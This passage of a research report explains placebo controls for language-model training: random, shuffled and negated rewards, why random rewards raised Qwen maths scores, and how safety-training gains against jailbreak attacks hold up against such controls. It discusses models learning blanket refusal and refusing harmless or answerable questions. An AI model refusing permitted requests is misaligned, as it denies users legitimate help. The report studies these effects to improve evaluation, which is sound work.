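|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 11.8 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 17.0 |

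Wu and colleagues class Qwen as strong at mathematics and both models as strong at Operation, and random rewards helped in all three cases. They class both models as weak on BBH, where random rewards hurt. They also class Llama as weak at mathematics, and it lost 5.7 points on MATH-500 with random rewards. Its reward-specific gain there is therefore nearly twice its total gain of 6.1 points. There is at least one exception to this pattern, since Qwen could do almost nothing on SynLogic at the start but gained 8.7 points from random rewards.

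The study also bears on a dispute about the Qwen results. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes them mainly to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's training data. Wu and colleagues checked for leaks by giving models the first part of each question and asking for the rest. Given 80% of the text, Qwen completed 40.2% of MATH-500 questions word for word, but none of those in Operation. Random rewards still added 26.4 points on Operation, so leaked questions cannot be necessary for the effect, though they may contribute to it in mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's responses are.

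Before any training, an auditor can use a little compute to apply pass@k to refusals, sampling the starting model several times on each harmful request and counting the requests it refuses at least once. If the model refuses most of them at least once, almost any training might make those refusals more frequent, so the random-reward run becomes especially important. However, this inference extends a finding about reasoning tasks to refusals, and the safety experiment below does not fit it well.

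### A safety result that passed the control

In October 2025, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, reported a safety method along with a random-reward run. Their reward uses no labels or judge. It depends on entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about each next token. If the model gives token v a probability P(v), the entropy at that point is:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

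Entropy is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the probability, and higher when many are plausible. The reward is the negative of the response's average entropy, so more confident responses get higher rewards. The researchers chose it because safety-trained models tend to refuse confidently. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average entropy was 0.477 in safe responses to attacks and 1.161 in harmful ones. Rewarding confidence should therefore make refusals more common, even though the reward doesn't measure harm.

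The researchers trained models on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, comparing four responses to each prompt as GRPO does. The test combined 100 harmful requests with 20 jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's refusals, such as presenting a request as fiction. The defence rate is the percentage of these attacks that the model refuses. They compared the intended reward with a random reward, a negated reward that favoured high entropy, and a reward for low perplexity. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns its own text a higher probability, so it is closely related to entropy.

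| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B, defence rate | Qwen2.5-3B, defence rate | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 84.3 | 84.7 | 49.0 | 66.3 |
| Random | 85.2 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 60.7 |
| Negated | 72.1 | 76.3 | 45.3 | 56.2 |
| Low perplexity | 98.7 | 97.6 | 50.8 | 65.5 |
| Intended (low entropy) | 99.1 | 98.7 | 51.2 | 66.4 |

For Llama, the total gain is 14.8 points, of which 99.1 − 85.2 = 13.9 points, or 94%, are reward-specific. For Qwen, 13.8 of the 14.0 points are reward-specific, or 99%. The corresponding share in the mathematics experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 26%. Thirty steps of training on these prompts with an uninformative reward barely raised either model's defence rate, so the safety gain depended on what the researchers rewarded.

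Training with the random reward lowered Qwen's MATH-500 score by 5.6 points, which suggests that it did change the model. This makes the flat defence rate more convincing, because it might otherwise mean only that the control run had barely changed the model.

The random reward added less than a point to the refusal rate. Both models already refused about 84% of the attacks, so the reasoning in *Mirage or Method?* suggests that it might have helped more. Refusing attacks may differ from solving problems in this respect, or the training may have been too short or too tightly constrained for the effect to appear. Shen and colleagues used the checkpoint at 30 steps because, with the intended reward, it balanced safety and other abilities well. A random reward can take longer to have an effect, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although different batch sizes make steps in the two studies hard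 to compare.

They also applied a penalty for departing from the starting model, which Shao and colleagues did not. With the intended reward, the defence rate was 99.7% under the weakest penalty they tried and 93.6% under the strongest. A weaker penalty might also have let the random reward move the defence rate further, in either direction.

Shen and colleagues do not report how they drew the random reward or how many times they ran each condition. If the random reward was binary, like a coin toss, it differed from the graded entropy reward in form as well as information. If they ran each condition only once, Llama's 0.9-point gain could be chance. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference of nearly 14 points that appeared in two model families, but both would matter if the difference were 2 points.

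### Blanket refusal and the role of entropy

The random-reward control does not rule out blanket refusal as an explanation, because the intended reward can encourage it and the random reward cannot. If refusals are the most confident responses to the training prompts, a model can get more reward by refusing anything that resembles those prompts. The benchmark would not penalise this, since all its requests are harmful. One scoring method identified refusals by stock openings such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and even "Hello!". The entropy method also did best when the researchers used language models as judges.

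The other scores show that Llama did not learn to refuse everything. A model that did would score zero in mathematics, but Llama's score rose slightly after training with the intended reward. Its responses also won 51.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, where the starting model's score was 50% by definition. However, few requests in these tests sound dangerous, so the tests could miss refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Shen and colleagues observed that longer training made models more conservative and that the models occasionally refused harmless questions.

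The 13.9 points could reflect better discrimination between safe and unsafe prompts, or only a greater readiness to refuse. Calculating d′ from XSTest refusals would help to show which, if it were done for the starting model and for the copies trained with the random and intended rewards.

The experiment also does not show that entropy is the cause, because several quite different signals can produce nearly the same defence rate. The low-perplexity reward came within 0.4 points of the intended reward for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen. A third method, which trained on pairs of responses labelled by safety, reached 98.2% and 97.5%.

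Confident responses may share other features that the reward favoured by accident. Refusals are often short and formulaic, and both features could lower their entropy. To test these explanations, researchers could reward short responses in one run and stock refusal phrases in another, with everything else unchanged. If either run reached 99%, it would suggest a much simpler explanation than the paper's, which is that models learn to trust their "safety instincts".

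## Why a score can rise when the reward carries no information

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points but hardly changed how often two safety-trained models refused attacks. An auditor needs to know how a random reward can raise a score in order to judge which of these results a new safety benchmark is likely to resemble. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, compares three proposed explanations and treats the question as open.

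### What GRPO does with a coin toss

GRPO converts the reward for each response, r, into an advantage, A:

A = (r − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

A positive advantage makes the tokens in a response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose four responses to a prompt receive the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation, both of which are 0.5, gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1.

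When GRPO assigns rewards at random, the expected advantage of every response is zero, whether it is right or wrong, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero and chance alone decides which response gets which. A rise in score therefore can't be explained by a good model being usually right. Most of the answers that random rewards reinforce are right, but so are most of the unrewarded answers, which GRPO penalises. If three of four responses are correct and two are rewarded at random, on average 1.5 correct responses get +1 and 1.5 get −1.

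Mao and colleagues proved that if the rewards are drawn independently of the responses, replacing the program that checks answers with any other checker leaves the course of training unchanged. The proof requires that nobody uses the checker to make decisions during training, such as when to stop. An auditor who picks the random-reward checkpoint with the best benchmark score breaks this condition.

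Even when the expected advantage is zero, each update changes the model, and several hundred updates can add up to a large change by chance. This drift can explain why the score rises in one run and falls in another. If the average score over many runs rises, something else must be favouring the better answers.

### How clipping could strengthen existing habits

One candidate is clipping. GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of responses, and clipping limits how far these updates can move a token's probability. Let R be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. For each token, GRPO tries to increase

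min(R × A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps R between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. When the advantage is positive, the formula gives no further reason to raise the token's probability once R passes 1.2. When it is negative, there is no further reason to lower the probability once R drops below 0.8.

*Spurious Rewards* shows that clipping stops random updates from cancelling out. When the ratio of a token's new probability to its earlier one is between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages balance. Above 1.2, only negative advantages still have an effect, so the average update lowers the token's probability. Below 0.8, only positive ones do, so the average update raises it. Clipping therefore moves the probability back towards its earlier value.

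Only half of this pull applies to likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward push never applies to it. For a token at 0.02, the push starts at 0.024. Over many batches, this difference could concentrate probability on whatever the model already tended to write. DAPO had described the same asymmetry in ordinary training, as Interconnects explains, and proposed a higher upper limit to give unlikely tokens more room.

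The limits move with each new batch, so clipping slows the growth of rare tokens but does not prevent it. A token whose probability reached its upper limit in every batch would go from 0.02 to above 0.5 in 18 batches.

### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. In one set of runs they switched it off in the code, and in two others they changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch, which keeps R at 1. Random rewards consistently raised the MATH-500 score with clipping but produced no meaningful improvement on average without it.

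The evidence is weaker than it looks. The runs with altered batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so their scores may have stayed flat partly because they trained less. Turning clipping off in the code avoided this mismatch, but the scores then varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy.

Chen and colleagues, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems and main settings, and found nearly the opposite. Scores often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. From the training settings, they calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

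That ratio alone does not rule out clipping, because it compares only sizes, not directions. Under a random reward, the ordinary signal changes direction from update to update, while a bias from clipping would stay in the same direction and add up. If each update moved a model 17 units in a random direction and 1 unit in a fixed one, the fixed movement would exceed the net random movement after about 290 updates. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against the clipping explanation.

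A 2025 research note by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RLOO and REBEL, which do not clip, raised the score under correct rewards but left it flat under random ones. Under random rewards, GRPO, which clips, raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another, and PPO, an older algorithm that also clips, could change it greatly too. In a simpler test with two options of equal average reward, GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while the basic policy-gradient method REINFORCE did not.

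The note attributes the changes in score to shortcuts in PPO and GRPO, such as clipping and normalisation. Clipping seems more likely than normalisation to cause a consistent bias, because dividing by the standard deviation leaves the expected advantage at zero. According to Chen and colleagues, the note also attributes the reported gains to artifacts of evaluation.

| Study of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Random reward with clipping | Random reward without clipping |
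|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards* | Consistent gains | No gain on average, with wide variation in some runs |
| *Exploration vs Exploitation* | Score can decline | Score often improves |
| Oertell and colleagues | Rises or falls, depending on the seed | Flat, using other algorithms |

The first two rows conflict. This may be because the prompts and software differed, or because there were too few runs for a process whose results vary so widely from run to run. An auditor should not assume that turning off clipping will make a random reward harmless.

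### Code reasoning

Stronger habits raise a score only if the habits help. The best-documented example is code reasoning, in which a model writes Python as part of its solution and predicts the output, because it has no means of running the code. According to *Spurious Rewards*, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained code before training. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (The paper also gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

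Training with a random reward gradually raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%. Other uninformative rewards raised it to about 90% within 15 steps. Correct rewards also raised the share at first, but it fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. Two models with similar scores may therefore have improved in different ways.

By a rough calculation, the shift to code could explain about half of the 21.4-point gain from the random reward. If answers with and without code kept their original accuracy, using code in 95.6% of answers would give a score of 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%, a gain of about 10 points. The rest would need another cause, such as more accurate code or less repetition. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding answers only for avoiding heavy repetition also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

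One experiment tested whether using code itself helps by making models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." The table shows their accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, without further training.

| Model | Usual prompt | Answer begins with Python | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 | −19.4 |
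| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 | −21.6 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | 18.6 | −2.8 |

OLMo2-7B-SFT already used code in 98.0% of its answers, but answers with code were right only 21.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for answers in words. Reinforcing its use of code would therefore not improve its accuracy.

Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for writing "python" had a similar effect to the prompt. After 20 steps, more than 99% of its answers contained code, and its score rose. The researchers also tested rewards that were withheld from any answer containing code. Under this rule, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but incorrect labels raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, and correct labels still helped. Code reasoning is therefore one useful habit among several. The same test can't be run on the random reward, because a reward withheld from answers containing code would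 no longer be random.

### Test problems in the training data

*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that random rewards mainly help Qwen recall leaked test problems. Researchers call such leaks contamination. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of each one.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
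| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished MATH-500 problems. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench are newer than the model. The pattern matches the earlier finding that random rewards helped much more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025.

The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with a given number of steps and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved the model, and it surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gradually disappeared as the number of steps rose to ten.

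This experiment shows that random rewards do not help Qwen on every kind of mathematics, but it does not isolate contamination as the cause. The new problems also differ from MATH-500 in difficulty and often have long decimal answers. We would expect the same result if random rewards helped only on tasks a model can already do well.

Mao and colleagues showed that random rewards can raise scores without leaked answers. They trained an early mid-training version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Its score rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs, mostly because four of them reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. But the effect was erratic across twelve versions from this stage of training, with average changes from −11.8 to +26.8 points and only three versions gaining more than 10.

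In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the trained Qwen model. As training with incorrect labels continued, Qwen assigned a higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but a lower one to the full text. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Copying internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original recovered much of the improvement, especially in the middle layers. Adjusting certain neurons in those layers could strengthen or weaken the effect.

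These interventions are good evidence that recall contributes to some of the gains, but poor evidence of how much. The study counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes that recall caused the improvement. It also chose MinervaMath as a contaminated benchmark because its score changed so much, although Qwen could complete almost none of its problems word for word. On LiveMathBench, performance improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards, which Yan and colleagues attribute to better formatting and existing abilities.

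Part of the published gain may also come from a poor prompt that lowered the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least outscore the untrained model with a better prompt.

### Entropy and misplaced rewards

Chen and colleagues think clipping has a different role. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping, meaning the model's answers became more predictable, and rose without it. Scores could improve in either case. On harder training problems, the clipped run fluctuated with little improvement. Becoming more confident helps a model that is usually right, but it can also make a model repeat its mistakes more consistently.

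Chen and colleagues also found gains in models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, including QwQ-32B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger one. Without clipping, this Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150. The result shows that the gains are not unique to Qwen models, but it does not rule out contamination, since the original Llama and the stronger model both show signs of exposure to MATH-500. Chen and colleagues point out that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not gain as much, which suggests that leaked problems alone do not explain the larger gains.

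To explain which models benefit, they propose a theory of reward misalignment. It compares the push that correct answers would receive from a perfect reward with the push they receive from coin tosses. In a group of G responses with n correct, the average loss is

n(G − n) / G

and its variance is a quarter of that. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Random rewards therefore disturb a strong model less, which fits the smoother training curves that Chen and colleagues observed. The formula gives 1.75 for a model with only 2 correct responses as well, so they add a second result. For the stronger model, more of the loss comes from failing to reward right answers than from rewarding wrong ones.

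This theory explains the smoother curves better than it explains the gains. The expected loss exactly cancels the push a perfect reward would have given, so random rewards provide no useful push on average, whether the model is strong or weak. Random rewards can harm a strong model less, but something else must explain any improvement.

The quality of the responses cannot be the whole explanation either, because two versions of OLMo-2 gained different amounts from identical responses and rewards. Mao and colleagues suggest that the prompt also matters. They replaced every training problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction alone may have produced the kind of response that training could then strengthen.

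*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) also reports that the effect depends on the training prompts. Random rewards could help within a narrow subject where the model was already good, but on a broad mixture of prompts they raised entropy and damaged the model's abilities. The paper's explanation is that random rewards most often go to the model's most likely responses, because the model writes those most often. In GRPO, those responses also receive the most random penalties, so this cannot be the full mechanism, although the difference between narrow and broad prompts may still be real.

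### Which explanations can be true together

Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations, because contamination concerns what training strengthens and clipping concerns how. *Reasoning or Memorization?* combines them, arguing that clipping lets the already likely tokens of memorised answers become even more likely. On ten-step arithmetic, a typical token has a probability near 0.5 and rarely leaves the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so clipping has little effect. Code reasoning fits the same account as another habit that training could strengthen, although the paper presents recall as the better explanation for MATH-500.

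The gains on newly generated problems conflict with the claim that contamination is the only cause. The OLMo-2 version that gained 26.8 points started at 13.5%, which conflicts with the claim that only strong models benefit. Chance seems to produce much of the movement in any one run, and the starting model and prompts seem to influence whether that movement helps. It is still unclear how much clipping adds.

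### What could carry over to refusals

None of these experiments measured refusals, so applying them to safety training is an inference. Refusal does have a parallel with code reasoning. An aligned model already tends strongly to refuse harmful requests, and every extra refusal raises the score on a benchmark that contains only such requests.

But a mechanism that strengthens likely responses would not always strengthen refusals. If a model begins its reply to a blunt request with a refusal 85% of the time, clipping allows that opening to become more common. The same mechanism would favour compliance if a jailbreak made compliance the more likely response. The effect on the score depends on how refusals are spread across the requests, as illustrated by two invented models with 100 requests each.

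| Model | Refusals before training | Score before | Score if every likely response becomes certain |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 70% of the time on all 100 requests | 70% | 100% |
| B | 95% of the time on 80 requests, 20% on the other 20 | 80% | 80% |

Model A would gain 30 points without learning anything about harm, while Model B would gain no points even though its behaviour would change on every request. An auditor can tell these cases apart by sampling each request repeatedly, as described for pass@k, and should publish the refusal rate for each request as well as the average.

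Random-reward training might also increase refusals by making a model more confident, which lowers the entropy of its responses. Across four aligned models and 1,000 jailbreak attempts, Shen and colleagues found that the average entropy of safe responses was 0.365 to 0.684 lower than that of harmful ones. But the random reward in the same study hardly changed the defence rate, so any such effect was probably weak there. The change could also have been small because the jailbreaks had already made compliance the more likely response, as for Model B.

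Other safety experiments also suggest that the content of the reward matters. *SafeGRPO* (2025) trained a text-and-image model using one reward for recognising unsafe content and another for how the model behaved. Removing either reward lowered safety scores on every benchmark. The weaker result for yes-or-no verdicts in *Jev-as-a-Reward* is similar evidence. If any kind of training were enough to raise scores, these changes should have made little difference. But neither comparison shows how much of the gain would remain if the reward carried no information.

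However, the placebo training in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* made a model refuse far more often without the intended reward, although it refused answerable questions rather than harmful requests. The small effect that Shen and colleagues found may therefore not hold for another model, algorithm or set of prompts.

A score can also rise because of contamination, meaning that the model saw the benchmark during earlier training. Shen and colleagues argue that familiarity is an advantage in safety, because developers want a model to know well which requests to refuse. That is a reasonable aim for training, but familiarity makes scores on a public benchmark harder to interpret. A model might recognise the benchmark's exact requests and refuse them, then comply when a user asks for the same thing in new words. To check for this, auditors can give the starting model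 the first part of each harmful request and see whether it completes the rest, as researchers did with MATH-500 problems. If training on random rewards raises the score on the published requests but not on newly written ones, that would also suggest recall.

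## Shuffling and negating the labels

When a random reward fails to reproduce a gain, an auditor knows that something about the intended reward mattered, but not what. The gain might depend on which responses received the reward, on which topics received it most often, or only on the reward being consistent from one step to the next. More selective changes to the labels can distinguish between these possibilities.

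### Four ways to change the labels

Suppose a dataset contains six responses, four to requests about weapons and two to requests about fraud. Developers label a response 1 if it is safe, which here always means a refusal, and 0 otherwise. The table shows their labels and four altered versions.

| Response | Intended | Shuffled across all six | Shuffled within each topic | One flipped | Negated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
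| Weapons, refuses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weapons, refuses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weapons, refuses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weapons, helps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraud, refuses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraud, helps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Number of 1s** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Matches with the intended labels** | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Shuffling the labels across all six responses keeps the number of 1s but breaks the link between labels and responses, apart from what survives by chance. Shuffling within each topic also keeps three 1s for weapons and one for fraud, so a model could still learn that responses about weapons get more reward. Flipping a share of the labels preserves most of the original link, while negating all of them reverses the link without weakening it.

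Every negated label is wrong, but swapping the 0s and 1s recovers the intended labels exactly. The labels shuffled across the whole set match the intended ones in four of six cases, but random reordering would produce 3.3 matches on average. The share of correct labels is therefore a poor guide to how much information the labels carry.

A short calculation makes this precise. Write each label y as +1 or −1 and flip it with probability ρ. Its average value becomes

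(1 − ρ) × y + ρ × (−y) = (1 − 2ρ) × y

Flipping 20% of the labels leaves 60% of the average signal, flipping 40% leaves 20%, and flipping half leaves none. Flipping all of them restores the full signal with the opposite sign. This holds only for binary labels. Knowing that an answer to a mathematics problem is wrong rules out only one of many possible answers, and the incorrect labels that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B were its own most common wrong answers, not reversals of the correct ones.

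How to negate a reward depends on the training method. In GRPO, multiplying every reward by −1 reverses every advantage, because the group average changes sign and the standard deviation does not. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one, so an auditor swaps the two. Fine-tuning has no exact equivalent, because a model fine-tuned on the rejected responses learns to imitate them, including any style they share with the chosen ones.

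The auditor should move only the labels and leave the examples in their original order. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested relabeling and reordering separately on AI agents that choose actions using a record of past actions and their scores. A language model's decisions changed when they swapped scores between actions, but not when they moved intact pairs of actions and scores to new positions. Order can matter for other systems, though. In five small networks trained to process such records one at a time, moving intact pairs changed 54% to 80% of decisions.

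### Earlier experiments with random labels

Machine learning researchers used random labels before they used random rewards. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with randomly assigned labels. On CIFAR10, which has ten classes, one network learned 100% of the random training labels but scored 9.78% on new images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it scored 85.75%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, a network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels.

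When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, error on new images rose steadily with the share randomised. The networks memorised the wrong labels while still learning from the right ones. Success on the training data is therefore no evidence that the labels were meaningful. A model can memorise shuffled labels because they stay the same each time training returns to an example, whereas a coin-toss reward is drawn again for every new response.

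*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that when a network trains on random labels, its parameters come to reflect the main patterns of variation in the images. Training on random labels first could help or hurt later training on new images, depending on the settings. These results are a reason not to treat a model trained on shuffled labels as equivalent to an untrained one.

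Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to check probes of a language model's internal activity. A probe that identifies nouns and verbs may be reading grammatical information from the model, or it may have memorised which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They defined selectivity as

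selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Of the two language model layers compared, the first gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

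Selectivity resembles reward-specific gain, and critics have found weaknesses that apply to both. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so memorisation works best. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe could have learned the random tags, since the underlying model may also help to learn them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which requires less tuning.

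Recent studies also match the control to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover an answer. Copying states from early in the reasoning works more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

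Random labels can do little harm when a model can already do the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 labelled examples in the prompts of six language models, using two prediction methods for each, and then replaced the labels with random ones. Performance usually fell by no more than 5 points, and it fell less when each random label appeared as often as it does in the real data. In three of four settings, examples with only incorrect labels kept between 92% and 100% of the benefit of correctly labelled ones. In the fourth, performance fell by nearly 10 points but was still better than with no examples.

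The examples helped in other ways, by showing the model which labels were possible and what the inputs looked like. When Min and colleagues replaced the labels with random English words, models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. Safety labels might similarly teach a model the expected form of an answer. But this experiment changed only the prompts of models from 2022 or earlier, so it shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how large it would be in training today.

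### Shuffled labels in alignment training

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tested a method that trains a model's internal activity instead of its responses. Using 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions, they trained each model to produce similar activity for actions that people judged alike. As a control, they shuffled the judgements among actions within each of five moral areas, such as care and harm, and repeated the training. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, in percent, where lower is safer.

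| Model | Before training | True judgements | Shuffled judgements | Share of the reduction that remained after shuffling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.17 | 14.72 | 23.83 | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.48 | 13.33 | 18.12 | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.00 | 13.67 | 17.33 | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 67% |

Training on the true judgements worked better for every model, but training on shuffled judgements also reduced attacks. This may be partly because the researchers chose the checkpoint from the shuffled run by how well its internal activity matched the true judgements on validation data, which let true labels influence the control. They acknowledge that the control was "not a zero-structure control". Shuffling within moral areas also preserved each action's area and the mix of judgements in that area.

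In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues measured the success rate of attacks throughout training. Shuffled judgements changed it by only about 1 point (interval −2 to +4), while true judgements lowered it by as much as 9.1 points. This is good evidence that the judgements themselves mattered for that model.

Other results look less favourable once the control is included. On XSTest, gpt-oss-20b's balanced accuracy rose from 54.38% to 88.95% with true judgements and to 87.60% with shuffled ones, so about 96% of the gain did not depend on matching judgements to actions. On DeceptionBench, the same model's attack success rate was lower with shuffled judgements (13.00%) than with true ones (16.24%). Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on XSTest fell from 87.30% to 82.70% with true judgements and hardly changed with shuffled ones. The model had begun to refuse more safe requests, so some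 of its HarmBench improvement may come from refusing more often overall.

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* includes a more carefully matched shuffle. A teacher model trained on code chose between two ordinary words in thousands of prompts unrelated to code, and a student model learned only from those choices. The student's score on HumanEval+, a coding test, rose from 43.29% to 51.22%. A simple shuffle of the teacher's choices produced a score of 46.19%.

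That shuffle could also change how often each word appears, so the researchers built a stricter control. It used every word exactly as often as the teacher had, departed from the starting model's choices equally often at each level of difficulty, and agreed with the teacher on half the prompts. Students trained on it scored 45.88%. Of the 7.93-point gain, 5.34 points therefore depended on which word the teacher chose for each prompt, and the other 2.59 appeared without that link. The interval for the 5.34 points is wide, from 1.22 to 9.60. The two controls scored within 0.31 points of each other, so word frequency and difficulty probably explain little of the result.

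Strict matching sometimes fails because no arrangement of the labels satisfies every condition. A simple shuffle is always possible, so an auditor can run it first and then add matched groups for each feature that might explain the gain, such as topic or response length. For GRPO, shuffling the recorded rewards within each prompt's group already matches the runs on prompt difficulty.

### Swapped and reassigned preferences

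A preference label can affect a model's behaviour even when the responses seem to have nothing to do with that behaviour. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) told a judge model that it loved a certain animal and had it compare strings of numbers written by a student model. The judge preferred the strings that this instruction made most likely. The researchers trained one copy of the student on the judge's preferences and another on the same preferences with each preferred and rejected string swapped. They asked both copies about their favourite animal.

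The table shows how often, in percent, each copy gave the target animal a higher probability than a control copy did. All results are for DPO. In the second set of experiments, the judge compared two strings and named its choice, as judges in ordinary training do.

| Type of judge | Animal | Original preferences | Swapped preferences |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Measures probabilities | Cat | 80 | 2 |
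| Measures probabilities | Lion | 96 | 4 |
| Measures probabilities | Panda | 44 | 28 |
| Names its choice | Cat | 82 | 100 |
| Names its choice | Lion | 72 | 100 |
| Names its choice | Panda | 54 | 66 |

For cats and lions, the judge that measured probabilities moved the two copies in opposite directions, as expected if the preferences carried the bias. When the judge named its choice, both copies usually favoured the animal more than the control did, and swapping the preferences strengthened the effect. Someone who tested only the original preferences would have seen 82% for cats and concluded that the judge had passed on its bias.

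Magistrali and colleagues trained the control copy on strings that a neutral judge rated likely, which is a consistent signal, unlike random labels. Both other copies might have beaten it partly because this training lowered its preference for the animal. Scores for the untrained student and for a copy trained on randomly assigned preferences would help show whether it did.

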